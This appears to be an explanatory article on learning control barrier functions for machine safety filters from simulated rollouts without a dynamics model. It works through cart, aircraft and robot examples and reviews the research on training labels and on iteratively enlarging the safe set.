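# Learning control barrier functions from simulated rollouts, without a dynamics model

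## What is a control barrier function, and where does it need a model?

A control barrier function gives each state of a machine a score. A score of zero or more means that the machine has not failed and that some course of action will keep it from failing. A negative score means that the machine has failed or that the function does not guarantee it can avoid failure. Engineers build the function into a safety filter, a program between the machine's controller and its motors. The filter passes on commands that are safe according to the scores and replaces the others, so the controller can be a human pilot, a hand-written rule or a neural network that nobody has proved safe.

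*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the theory behind these functions to the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a moving system stays inside a given set forever. In the 2000s, researchers who wanted to prove machines safe rediscovered much the same result and called their functions barrier certificates. Later work extended the idea to machines whose actions can be controlled, and the definition now in use dates from 2014.

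Finding such a function normally takes equations that describe how the machine moves. Squires, Konda and colleagues (2021) proposed learning it from simulated runs instead in *Model-Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers*, and tried this on two aircraft that must not collide. Their method is "model-free" in the sense that it does not need usable equations of motion, but it still calls a simulator thousands of times.

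### Failed states and doomed states

The state x of a machine is the list of numbers that, together with the next action u, settles what happens next. For a cart on a straight track, two numbers are enough: its position p and its velocity v. If time advances in short steps, the dynamics are a rule f that turns the present state and action into the next state:

x′ = f(x, u)

We also have to define failure. A safety measure ρ(x) does this by giving the current state x a number that is negative exactly when that state is a failure. For two aircraft, it can be the distance between them minus the minimum allowed distance. For the cart, which must stay at or above position 0, it is the position p.

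*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) divides all states into three kinds: those in which the system has already failed, those from which some way of acting avoids failure forever, and irrecoverable states, in which failure has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided. Its example of an irrecoverable state is a car approaching an obstacle so fast on a slippery road that it will hit the obstacle even under full braking. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this problem as fundamental to safety-critical control: an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable.

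The cart shows the gap in numbers. Squires and colleagues use one with a time step of 0.1 and a braking acceleration of 1:

p′ = p + 0.1 v
v′ = v + 0.1 u

It starts at p = 0.5 with v = −1, so it rolls towards 0, and it brakes with u = 1 at every step.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
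| Velocity | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

The cart travels 0.1 × (1.0 + 0.9 + … + 0.1) = 0.55 before it stops, but it started only 0.5 from zero. It crosses zero on the eighth step and comes to rest at −0.05. If 1 is the strongest braking available, the starting state is doomed, even though p is positive there and the safety measure doesn't indicate a problem. With stronger brakes the same start might be safe, so whether a state is doomed depends on the available actions as well as the state itself.

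The case is also close, since a smoothly moving cart would need exactly 0.5 by the textbook formula v²/2 and would stop on the line. The extra 0.05 arises because each step updates the position using the old velocity, so the brakes take effect one step late.

### The barrier condition

A function h is a control barrier function, in discrete time, if it meets two requirements. It is negative at every failed state. And from every state x with h(x) ≥ 0, at least one available action u leads to a next state x′ = f(x, u) with

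h(x′) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x),

where the filter rate λ is a fixed number from 0 to 1. The states that h scores at zero or more make up the safe set. A machine that starts there and always takes an action that satisfies the inequality never leaves, and the proof takes two lines:

h(x₁) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x₀) ≥ 0, because neither factor is negative;
by repetition, h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − λ)ᵏ h(x₀) ≥ 0 for every later step k.

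Since every failed state has a negative score, the machine never reaches one. Control theorists call a set forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. Tan and colleagues point out that the condition lets a check of a single step replace reasoning about the dynamics over a long horizon. Whoever constructs h still has to account for the long horizon in advance.

The filter rate sets how fast the score may fall. At λ = 0 the score cannot fall at all, and at λ = 1 it can drop to zero in one step. In between, the permitted drop shrinks as the score shrinks, so the machine can move freely in the middle of the safe set but must slow its approach to the edge. Ames and colleagues explain that earlier definitions in effect forbade any fall in the score, which is stricter than safety requires. Their own condition, for continuous time, limits the rate of change of h. Agrawal and Sreenath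 (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, adapted the idea to discrete steps, the form that suits a simulator. The discrete guarantee covers only the instants at which the steps end, so a machine could in principle fail and recover between two of them, as Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Sim2CBF*.

The safety measure itself cannot serve as h for the cart. From p = 0.05 and v = −1, the next position is −0.05 whatever the action, because an action changes the velocity first and the position only a step later. One possible repair is to allow more speed at a greater distance. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) examines this repair on a smoothly moving version of the cart whose acceleration lies between −1 and 1. With the sign flipped so that positive means safe, the paper's candidate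 is h = v + cp for some constant c. It is valid only for c = 0, which forbids every movement towards the line. With c = 1, for example, a cart at p = 4 with v = −4 scores exactly 0 and counts as safe, but it needs a distance of 8 to stop.

A function that does work scores each state by the lowest position the cart would reach under full braking. Adding up the steps as in the table gives, for a cart that moves towards 0 at a velocity that is a multiple of 0.1,

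h(x) = p − v²/2 − |v|/20,

and h(x) = p for a cart at rest or moving away. The doomed start scores 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.05 = −0.05, as it should. One step of full braking leaves the score of an approaching cart unchanged, since the cart is still heading for the same stopping point, so an action that satisfies the barrier condition always exists. The recipe of following a fixed rule and recording the worst moment also works for machines far more complicated than a cart, where the result goes by the name of rollout value.

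### The safety filter

The nominal controller, which pursues the task and may be unsafe, proposes an action. The filter applies the nearest admissible action, meaning the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition on h in the current state. If the proposed action is already admissible, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the cart is at p = 0.6 with v = −0.8, and that it can accelerate by −1, 0 or 1. Its score is 0.6 − 0.32 − 0.04 = 0.24. The nominal controller outputs −1.

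| Action | Next position | Next velocity | Next score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (speed up towards 0) | 0.52 | −0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0 (coast) | 0.52 | −0.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 (brake) | 0.52 | −0.7 | 0.24 |

With λ = 1, the next score must be at least 0, and the filter lets the request through. With λ = 0.5, it must be at least 0.12, so the filter makes the cart coast. With λ = 0.1, it must be at least 0.216, which only braking achieves. All three settings keep the cart safe, but the filter intervenes earlier when λ is smaller. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also describes how a smaller rate keeps the state further from the boundary.

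With only three actions, a computer can try them all. Squires and colleagues do much the same, allowing each simulated aircraft three turn rates, because searching a continuous range of actions is in general a hard (nonconvex) optimisation problem. In continuous time the search is often much easier. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, which existing software can do quickly and reliably. But setting up that program requires the slope of h and the equations of motion.

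### Where the dynamics come in

The rule f is used in two places. The first is in constructing h, since the formula for the cart came from adding up its equations of motion until the cart stopped. The second is in running the filter, because the last column of the table above requires the next state for each candidate action. Even a perfect h would not be enough to work out where each action leads.

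Even when h is learned without the dynamics f, the filter that uses h may still need a model. Squires and colleagues state that this is true of their method unless a further network learns the change in score. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) also learns a barrier function from recorded data without any dynamics, but uses a dynamics model to compute the filter's constraint. According to *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), most safety filters rely on a model both to construct the function and to run the filter. When that model is an estimate, its errors compound with the errors in the learned function. He and colleagues avoid the prediction step by using a function that scores a state and a candidate action together.

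### When nobody has the equations

Some machines are too complicated to describe fully with equations that a designer can work with. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues flew a filter built on barrier functions on a modified F-16, as reported in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). In 14 test scenarios, the filter supervised a pilot who sometimes deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. To design it, the team modeled the aircraft as a point mass with eight state variables, left out wind, and treated the response to commands as a simple lag. The altitude and airspace limits held throughout, but the measured g-force overshot its limits by fractions of a g. The team had enforced the g-force limit by capping the command, without a barrier function, and attributes the overshoot to the real actuators being more complicated than a simple lag. The team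 also states that the safety assurances depend on the chosen model. The flights are good evidence that a crude model can be enough, at least for limits of this kind and with some margin.

Contact is also hard to model accurately. Knoedler and colleagues describe a household robot that has to take an object from a shelf without toppling a cereal box. The robot must keep the box from tilting too far, but how its push changes the tilt is difficult to model. The usual solution is a more cautious constraint, such as a ban on touching the box or a cap on speed, which can rule out harmless movements.

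Sometimes the equations exist, but their owner will not share them. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test simulated ships whose subsystems may come from different suppliers. Each supplier can compile its subsystem into machine code, so others can run it and exchange inputs and outputs with it without seeing the algorithm.

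### Equations, simulators and recordings

A method can do the most when its designer has the system's equations. The designer can then take derivatives, sometimes write down a formula for h, and in favourable cases obtain a proof. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls a system with known equations a white box, and calls a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about. By that definition, a neural network with billions of parameters is a black box even if every parameter is known.

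*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access to a simulator as the ability to supply a state, an action and a disturbance and get back the next state. With this access, a designer can start a run from any state and try any action, even on the paper's simulated four-legged robot, whose state has 36 numbers. But the simulator may not provide reliable derivatives, which the standard quadratic program needs. A real simulator can also give less access than the definition assumes. The compiled ship components may expose only part of their internal state, and a designer who cannot read or set the full state cannot start a run from a chosen x.

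A fixed set of recorded data gives the least information about the dynamics. It consists of transitions, each a state, the action taken there and the state that followed, so there is no way to test what a different action would have done. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, work under this restriction because new runs can be expensive, and dangerous if a half-trained filter is controlling them. Where the dynamics are unknown, they fit a model to the same recordings and use it both to train the barrier function and to run the filter, so both steps depend on how good the recordings are.

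## How does a simulated run become a safety value?

To score a state x of any machine that a computer can simulate, first choose a fallback policy π, a rule that gives an action for every state (full braking, in the cart's case). Then start the simulator at x, let π choose all the actions, and record the lowest safety measure along the way. That number is the rollout value of x:

h(x) = the minimum of ρ(x₀), ρ(x₁), ρ(x₂), …, where x₀ = x and xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ)).

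The simulator computes each next state, so nobody has to write f down. Squires and colleagues call π an evasive maneuver.

### Why the rollout value is a barrier function

A barrier function has to be negative at every failed state. The rollout value h(x) meets this requirement because the run from x includes x itself, so h(x) can't be higher than ρ(x), which is negative when x is a failed state.

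It also has to satisfy the barrier condition. Suppose h(x₀) ≥ 0, and take one step with π, which leads to x₁. From there π goes on to x₂, x₃ and so on, exactly the states it would have visited on the run from x₀. Therefore

h(x₁) = min(ρ(x₁), ρ(x₂), …) ≥ min(ρ(x₀), ρ(x₁), ρ(x₂), …) = h(x₀) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x₀).

The first inequality holds because removing a number from a list cannot lower its minimum. The second holds because h(x₀) is not negative. So the action π gives always satisfies the barrier condition, whatever the filter rate. This is the first theorem of Squires and colleagues. It implies that, inside the safe set, a filter that uses the exact rollout value always has at least one admissible action.

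The argument doesn't extend to states with a negative score. The cart's doomed start scores −0.05. At λ = 0.5, the condition would require the next score to be at least −0.025, but braking only keeps it at −0.05.

The proof doesn't require π to be good at avoiding harm, so a poor policy still gives a valid barrier function, but one with a small safe set. Squires and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that fly straight at each other. If π is "keep flying straight", they collide however far apart they start, and the rollout value is minus the minimum allowed distance, even though either pilot could have turned in plenty of time. A negative rollout value therefore means only that π fails from that state, and another policy might still avoid harm. For the cart, a negative value does mean that every policy fails, because none stops it sooner than full braking.

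The proof requires π to be deterministic. If π picked its actions at random, the run from x₁ might not be the tail of the run from x₀. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they trained teams of simulated robots in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*. Their learning method needs random actions to explore, so they run each policy twice, once with random actions to learn the task and once with its most likely actions to learn the barrier function. When they used the random runs for both to save simulation time, the robots became less safe and worse at the task.

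### From runs to training pairs

A filter could in principle run the simulator whenever it needs a score. But it needs a score for every candidate action at every control step, and each run may be long. Squires and colleagues consider this too slow when π itself has to solve an optimisation problem at each step. They do the simulation in advance and train a network on the results:

1. Draw a starting state x₀ at random.
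2. Run the simulator for T steps under π and keep the lowest safety measure, ρ_min.
3. Store the pair (x₀, ρ_min).
4. After N runs, fit a network ĥ that makes the sum of (ĥ(x₀) − ρ_min)² over all pairs as small as possible.

The output ĥ(x), called the fitted value, estimates the rollout value with one pass through the network instead of a whole simulation.

The random starts have to include unsafe ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Squires and colleagues explain that the network would otherwise be biased towards classifying states as safe. Training on only positive labels doesn't teach the network to output negative numbers. The network also needs examples from both sides of the safe set's edge to locate it, and that edge is where the filter has to act.

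The horizon T should be long enough that nothing can go wrong afterwards. For aircraft, Squires and colleagues suggest setting T to the battery life. Stopping too early can produce a wrong label. For example, the cart that eventually fails is still at 0.10 after five steps.

Here are two runs of the cart under full braking, one from the doomed start and one from the state in the earlier filter example.

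| Start (p, v) | Safety measure at each step | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1.0) | 0.50, 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.16, 0.10, 0.05, 0.01, −0.02, −0.04, −0.05 | −0.05 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.60, 0.52, 0.45, 0.39, 0.34, 0.30, 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.24 |

The two carts start with similar safety measures, 0.5 and 0.6, but their labels have opposite signs. The network has to learn from many such pairs how position and velocity together determine the label.

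Each run contains more pairs than the one shown in the table. The doomed cart's second state, (0.4, −0.9), can be treated as the start of its own run, whose minimum is also −0.05. Squires and colleagues store only one pair per run. Using every state requires no extra simulation, but neighbouring pairs are nearly alike, and a state near the end of a run has few recorded steps after it by which to judge its safety.

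For their two aircraft, Squires and colleagues made 50,000 runs. The starting positions lay within 200 metres of the origin along each axis, with any heading, and both aircraft flew at 15 metres per second. As π they used a controller that steers each aircraft to its next waypoint and ignores the other aircraft, so the first barrier function came from a policy with no collision avoidance at all. They also capped the safety measure at 50, which makes the labels easier to scale and leaves the sign of every label unchanged. (The paper prints a maximum in this formula where a minimum must be meant, since the printed version would make every state safe.)

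Squared error penalises an estimate that is 0.1 too high as much as one that is 0.1 too low. In the filter, however, an estimate that is too low causes unnecessary intervention, while one that is too high can let the machine enter a state from which π fails.

### Letting the network finish the run

If failure can come late, full runs are expensive. So and colleagues avoid them in their method, the policy neural barrier function. A run of any length can be cut in two, and its minimum is the lower of the minima of the two parts:

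h(x₀) = min{ lowest ρ from x₀ to xₙ, h(xₙ) }.

So the simulator only has to cover the first n steps. For the rest, So and colleagues use the network's own current estimate at xₙ. Each stored record is a triple of the start, the worst safety measure in the short run and the state at its end. The training target for x₀ is

y = min{ lowest ρ from x₀ to xₙ, ĥ(xₙ) },

and training again reduces the squared difference between ĥ(x₀) and y. As the network improves, its targets improve too, without any new simulation. In reinforcement learning, where machines learn by trial and error, this use of an estimate to train itself is called bootstrapping.

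On the cart, a four-step run from (0.5, −1.0) ends at (0.16, −0.6), and the lowest position so far is 0.16. If the network correctly outputs −0.05 for the end state, the target is −0.05, the same label as the full run gives. If it outputs 0.10 instead, the target is 0.10, and the network wrongly learns that a start that leads to failure is safe.

The method of So and colleagues works in continuous time and uses equations of motion. They list the need for an accurate dynamics model as a limitation, although the training target uses only recorded runs. Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to discrete time and unknown dynamics. The theorem behind their version is essentially the one Squires and colleagues had already proved.

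### A constant that fits perfectly

The recursive target has a flaw that full-run labels don't have. Suppose the network outputs the same number c for every state, and c is lower than any safety measure the machine can meet, say −100 for the cart. Then the target is min{ lowest ρ, −100 } = −100 for every record. The prediction matches the target everywhere and the training error is zero, although the network has learned nothing and scores every state as unsafe. (With the opposite sign, which So and colleagues use, the culprit is a large positive constant.)

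An exact solution of the recursive equation can be wrong only by being too low. Following the equation along a run shows that ĥ(x₀) is no higher than the safety measure at any point on the run, so it is no higher than the rollout value. Values that are too low cause needless alarms and, in the extreme case, an empty safe set.

The usual cure is a discount, which mixes some of the present safety measure into every target. For one-step runs, with x′ the next state under π and γ a number below 1, the equation becomes

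h_γ(x) = (1 − γ) ρ(x) + γ min{ ρ(x), h_γ(x′) }.

The constant c = −100 no longer satisfies the equation. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side for a cart at p = 0.5 is 0.05 − 90 = −89.95, so the next round of training pulls the estimate up. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) proves that a more general version of the equation, which also scores actions and disturbances, has exactly one solution for a fixed policy. If two candidate functions differ by at most d at any state, inserting them into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd, because taking the minimum with the same ρ(x) cannot widen the gap and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Repeating this step shrinks the gap towards zero, so there can't be two different solutions.

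The price is that the one solution is no longer the rollout value. The doomed cart start shows by how much:

| Discount factor γ | Discounted value of (0.5, −1.0) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | −0.03 |
| 1 (rollout value) | −0.05 |

At γ = 0.9, the good positions early in the run outweigh the failure at the end, so the start counts as safe even though it leads to failure. Discounting always errs in this direction, because each step mixes in a present safety measure that is never below the worst one still to come. So and colleagues therefore note that a discounted value does not satisfy the barrier condition. They use the discount only as a training aid, in a continuous-time version where a discount rate of zero means no discount. The rate starts small and positive, which keeps the network from settling on the constant early, and then falls gradually to zero.

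### Full runs or short ones?

If both the simulator and π are deterministic, the label from a full run is exact up to the horizon T, and the network's error at one state never affects the label of another. Recursive targets need only short stretches of data, so a machine can learn from them while it is operating. But they pass errors from state to state, and they are slow to reflect distant failures. With one-step targets, a failure takes 50 rounds of updates to affect the value of a state 50 steps earlier.

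*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares full-run labels, discounted one-step targets and a compromise between them on a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot had to keep its balance on flat ground, on slopes and stairs, and while balls flew at it. The network's input was 123 to 310 numbers describing the robot's state. The compromise uses short runs of random length, capped at 200 steps. Its target is the worst safety measure in the short run, combined only some of the time with the network's estimate at the end of that run. Sometimes leaving the estimate out rules out the constant solution, much as a discount does.

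A state is false-safe if the network scored it as safe but the robot went on to fail from it. The table gives false-safe states as a percentage of all states from which the robot went on to fail.

| Training target | Flat ground | Slopes and stairs | Flying balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 0.09 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Random length, nominal average 100 steps | 0.21 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Random length, average 20 steps | 0.38 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
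| Random length, average 2 steps | 32 | 45 | 48 |
| One step, discounted | 49 | 60 | 60 |

Networks trained on one-step targets missed about half of the failures or more, which would make a filter built on them close to useless. Some of that is due to the set-up. Chen and colleagues trained for only 2,000 updates, and their networks started out scoring every state as clearly safe, so a failure counted as a miss if training had not yet carried its effect back to the earlier state. They chose the optimistic start because false alarms in the starting values can reinforce themselves through the minimum in the target. The discount factor also stopped at 0.99, which gives a failure 100 steps away a weight of only 0.37. More training might narrow the gap. The comparison also favours full-run labels, because the researchers evaluated all the networks against labels of that kind.

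Long runs had less of an advantage on recordings from a real G1 that the researchers pushed off balance on flat ground. With full-run labels, 20% of failures went undetected, compared with 19% for an average of two steps. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensors make the distant future hard to predict, so a network that relies more on near-term signals does better.

They regard full-run labels as an ideal that is rarely available in practice, because complete runs take a lot of effort to collect and their start and end are hard to define. This objection is fair for a robot that learns while operating, but weaker for a designer whose simulator can start anywhere and run to the end, as Squires and colleagues assume. Full-run labels are then the natural choice, unless failures can come so late that simulating up to them takes too long.

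### More than one way out

A rollout value depends on a single policy, and a state can look lost only because that policy is the wrong one for it. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, label each state by trying a whole library of emergency maneuvers. Their machine is a simulated small racing car. The library has 22 entries: three strengths of braking, each with six ways of steering, and four swerves at full throttle. From each sampled state they simulate every maneuver for 1.5 seconds, including the delays of the steering and the motor, and note the smallest clearance to the obstacle. The label is

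y = tanh( (largest of the 22 smallest clearances) / κ ),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign, and κ sets the scale. With the clearance as the safety measure, each smallest clearance is a rollout value over a short horizon, and the label takes the best of them. A state is safe if at least one maneuver works. The authors call this a viability label, as opposed to a geometric label, which records only whether the car is outside the obstacle at that moment. They then fit a network by squared error, with unsafe states counting five times as much as safe ones.

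To see how much the two kinds of label differ, they sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle. Of the states that were safe by geometry, 2.6% were unsafe by viability, meaning the car had not hit anything but none of the 22 maneuvers could keep it safe. The share was 0.34% below 1 metre per second and 4.4% above 4 metres per second. At 5 metres per second, the learned unsafe region extended about 1.5 metres beyond the obstacle on the side the car approached from. A barrier function trained on distance alone would be most wrong at high speed, where a crash does the most damage. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on a simulated transport task, where their robots were less safe with the raw safety measure than with the learned rollout value.

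Enlarging the library from one maneuver to 18 reduced the share of geometrically safe states counted as lost from 6.5% to 2.6%, though the last four maneuvers made almost no difference. So about 60% of the states lost with the single maneuver could be saved by another one in the library. Extending the horizon beyond half a second changed nothing. Vamsi and colleagues say this is because every maneuver has brought the car to rest by then, which is hard to reconcile with swerves at full throttle.

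The labels also depend on the simulator, which here is a network the authors trained on recorded motion. Its predicted position over one second is off by a median of 8.5 centimetres, so the barrier network may be trained on the wrong label for a state where the maneuver avoids failure by less than that.

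## Can repeating the procedure enlarge the safe set?

A designer can write more maneuvers to enlarge the safe set, as Vamsi and colleagues did for their racing car, but has to think of each one. Squires and colleagues use the method itself to get better maneuvers. They build a safety filter from the first barrier function, use the filtered controller as the next fallback policy, and run the simulations again.

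### Two maneuvers that forbid too much

The aircraft problem comes from *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues, 2019). Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and can turn only at a limited rate, so the distance between two of them is not a barrier function. If they face each other at the same altitude and at exactly the minimum distance, they have not failed yet, but whatever they do next, they close in at twice their minimum flying speed or more. The 2019 paper instead scores each state by how close the aircraft would come under one of two fixed maneuvers, in which both fly straight or both turn in the same direction at the same rate. This closest approach has a formula, so the filter can compute it in flight.

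Two aircraft that face each other will collide if both fly straight, however far apart they are. An aircraft might therefore have to react to another one beyond the range of its sensors, and a hostile pilot could force it off course from far away just by pointing their own aircraft at it.

Turning solves that problem but creates another. If the maneuver is a left turn and two aircraft are about to pass on each other's left, the turns take them towards each other. If their flight paths are less than four turn radii apart, turns begun at a certain point on the approach end in a collision. At the speed and turn rate of the 2021 simulations (15 metres per second and 12 degrees per second), the turn radius is about 72 metres. Two aircraft due to pass 200 metres apart would collide if each began turning about 66 metres before the point where they draw level. The filter has to keep them out of that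 state, so it sends them on a large detour to pass each other on the right. They end up barely more than the minimum distance of 25 metres apart, although they would have passed at 200 metres without a filter.

Simulating further ahead doesn't enlarge the safe set when the fallback policy is what limits it. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) gives the example of an inverted pendulum with a single fallback policy, where the safe set stops growing beyond a certain horizon.

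### The filtered controller becomes the fallback policy

One round of the repetition works as follows:

1. Take a barrier function h, for example one fitted to runs of the nominal controller.
2. Let π⁺ be the nominal controller with a filter built on h.
3. From random starting states, run the simulator under π⁺ and record the lowest safety measure of each run.
4. Fit a network to the results. Its output estimates h⁺, the rollout value of π⁺, and serves as h in the next round.

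The third step is slow because the filter has to search for an admissible action at every simulated time step. With three turn rates for each of two aircraft, it compares nine combinations each time.

If the values are exact, the safe set cannot shrink. Take any x₀ with h(x₀) ≥ 0. Since h is a barrier function, the filter keeps the run under π⁺ away from failed states:

ρ(xₖ) ≥ 0 for every k, and therefore h⁺(x₀) = min{ρ(x₀), ρ(x₁), …} ≥ 0.

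So every state in the old safe set is also in the new one. This holds for any nominal controller, even an unsafe one, because the filter corrects its actions.

A state's score may still fall. In the earlier filter example, the cart at p = 0.6 with v = −0.8 scored 0.24 under full braking. With λ = 1, the filter let the nominal controller speed the cart up towards the line, to a state that scored 0.07. The new rollout value of the start is therefore at most 0.07, which still counts as safe.

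### Where new safe states come from

The theorem guarantees that the safe set will not shrink, but not that it will grow. Squires and colleagues show that it can grow when the cart starts at p = 0.5 and v = −1. If the fallback policy brakes at 1, the cart stops at −0.05, so the starting state is unsafe. If the nominal controller brakes at 2 and the cart can brake that hard, the filter allows it. The cart then travels 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3 and stops at 0.2, so the starting state is now in the safe set.

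In this example the improvement came from the nominal controller, which already braked harder than the fallback policy. The filter can also improve on the fallback policy without the nominal controller's help. Suppose the first fallback policy only coasts, so that with a horizon of 100 steps a cart moving towards the line scores p + 10v. The state (0.6, −0.8) scores −7.4. Coasting or speeding up would lower the score, while braking raises it to −6.48, so a filter that comes as close as it can to meeting the barrier condition will brake until the cart stops at 0.24. After one repetition the state counts as safe, even though the first fallback policy never braked and the nominal controller may have been accelerating towards the line.

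The same thing can happen with two aircraft facing each other. If one turns by 12 degrees, which takes a second, and both then fly straight, they no longer collide. From 400 metres apart, they would miss each other by about 42 metres. The first bit of turning therefore improves the straight-flight score, even though straight flight involves no turning.

In all these cases, the growth depends on what the filter does outside the current safe set, where perhaps no action satisfies the barrier condition. Squires and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote and suggest adding a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition at a penalty.

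Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, specify how the policy acts outside the safe region as well as inside it. In each round, the new policy pursues the task inside the current region, using only actions that keep the machine there. Outside the region, it ignores the task and takes the action that leads to the best safety score under the old policy. One score they use depends on how long the machine has left before it fails. With this score, any state that has not failed and has an action leading into the safe region joins the region in the next round. They prove that the region never shrinks and converges to the largest one possible. Their proof requires finitely many states and actions, a deterministic machine and exact scores, so it does not cover a neural network fitted to samples.

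*Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) similarly splits the task between two controllers, for machines with known equations. One keeps the machine inside a small region known to be safe, and the other, which is better at reaching that region from far away, can enlarge it.

### More safe states, fewer admissible actions

A larger safe set does not always mean that the filter intervenes less. Squires and colleagues demonstrate this with the cart at p = 2 and v = −1, a filter rate of 0.9 and a fallback policy that brakes at 0.5. By their calculation, the filter admits any acceleration of −3.77 or more. They then choose a nominal controller that brakes at 1 in exactly this state and at 0.5 everywhere else. After one repetition, the limit is −3.67. An acceleration of −3.7 was admissible before and is no longer, although the safe set has not shrunk. (Following each run until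 the cart stops gives limits of about −3.19 and −3.15 instead, which differ in the same direction.)

The barrier condition requires the next score to be at least a fixed fraction of the present one, which is one tenth when λ = 0.9. The harder first braking step raises the present score from 0.95 to 1.045, so the next score must now be at least 0.1045, up from 0.095. The possible next states score the same as before, because the policy is unchanged from there on. The filter therefore has to reject a few actions that used to satisfy the condition.

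### The maximum of two barrier functions

To keep the benefits of earlier rounds, Squires and colleagues combine the barrier functions by taking the highest score. Let g and h be two barrier functions with the same filter rate, and let

m(x) = max{ g(x), h(x) }.

Then m is also a barrier function, and its safe set contains every state that either g or h scores as safe. It is negative at failed states because g and h both are. For the barrier condition, take a state x with m(x) ≥ 0 and suppose that h has the higher score there, so m(x) = h(x). Some action leads to a next state x′ with h(x′) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x). For the same action,

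m(x′) ≥ h(x′) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x) = (1 − λ) m(x).

If g has the higher score, the same argument works with g and h exchanged.

The proof also shows that, at each state, m admits every action that the higher-scoring function admits. In the first version of the paper, from July 2021, Squires and colleagues claimed that m admits every action that either function admits in its own safe set. This is wrong because m's condition on the next state is stricter than the lower-scoring function's. In the later version, they claim only that, at each state, m admits all the actions of at least one of the two functions.

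An example in the later version shows the difference. One fallback policy always brakes with a deceleration of 1, while the other coasts until the cart reaches position 0.5 and then brakes with a deceleration of 5. The scores match p = 1 and v = −1, although the paper prints p = 2.

| Barrier function | Score | Lowest admissible acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Always brake at 1 | 0.45 | −2.56 |
| Coast, then brake at 5 | 0.25 | −6.78 |
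| Maximum of the two | 0.45 | −6.48 |

The maximum of the two functions admits far more than the first but slightly less than the second. A filter built on the maximum can therefore always use the fallback policy whose function currently has the higher value, but it may reject the other policy's action.

In continuous time, the maximum causes another difficulty because the filter needs the slope of the score, which can jump where one function overtakes the other. A smooth approximation of the maximum removes the jump but makes the filter somewhat more conservative. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a variable to the filter's optimisation problem that relaxes the condition on functions whose scores are below the maximum. The method is used to join several small safe regions of a simulated spacecraft with tightly limited actuators. A filter built on just one of the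 regions would confine the spacecraft to it.

### Storing the maximum instead of every network

After L rounds, the exact maximum requires L networks, and the filter has to query all of them for every candidate action. Squires and colleagues avoid this by changing the training label. For each starting state, they compare the previous network's output with the result of the new run and store the higher number:

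label = max{ ĥ(x₀), lowest safety measure in the new run }.

One new network then learns the combined scores and replaces the old one. The theorem about the maximum assumes exact barrier functions, but this label contains a fitted value. An old estimate that was too high therefore stays in the label even when the new run ends in a collision.

In the aircraft simulations, Squires and colleagues repeated the procedure for five rounds. They plotted the positions of the second aircraft that the network scored as unsafe, for four headings. The unsafe regions were smaller after the fifth round than after the first, as the theorem predicts for exact values. But the regions could also have shrunk because the network overestimated the values, and a small share of the starts it scored as safe still led to collisions.

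A designer who has the equations of motion can check each addition to the safe set before relying on it. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) enlarges the safe set while the machine is running. The method follows the fallback policy's predicted path and stores a chain of overlapping balls of states around it. Each chain must end in a region already known to be safe or in an earlier ball, and the sizes of the balls must satisfy an inequality that bounds how fast nearby paths can spread apart. Uzun and Daş prove that the enlarged set stays safe as the filter adds more chains. With the enlarged set, a simulated quadrotor could complete its task with a shorter prediction horizon than the standard method needed. Checking the inequality requires a bound on the dynamics, which a black-box simulator does not supply.

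### Repetition on larger machines

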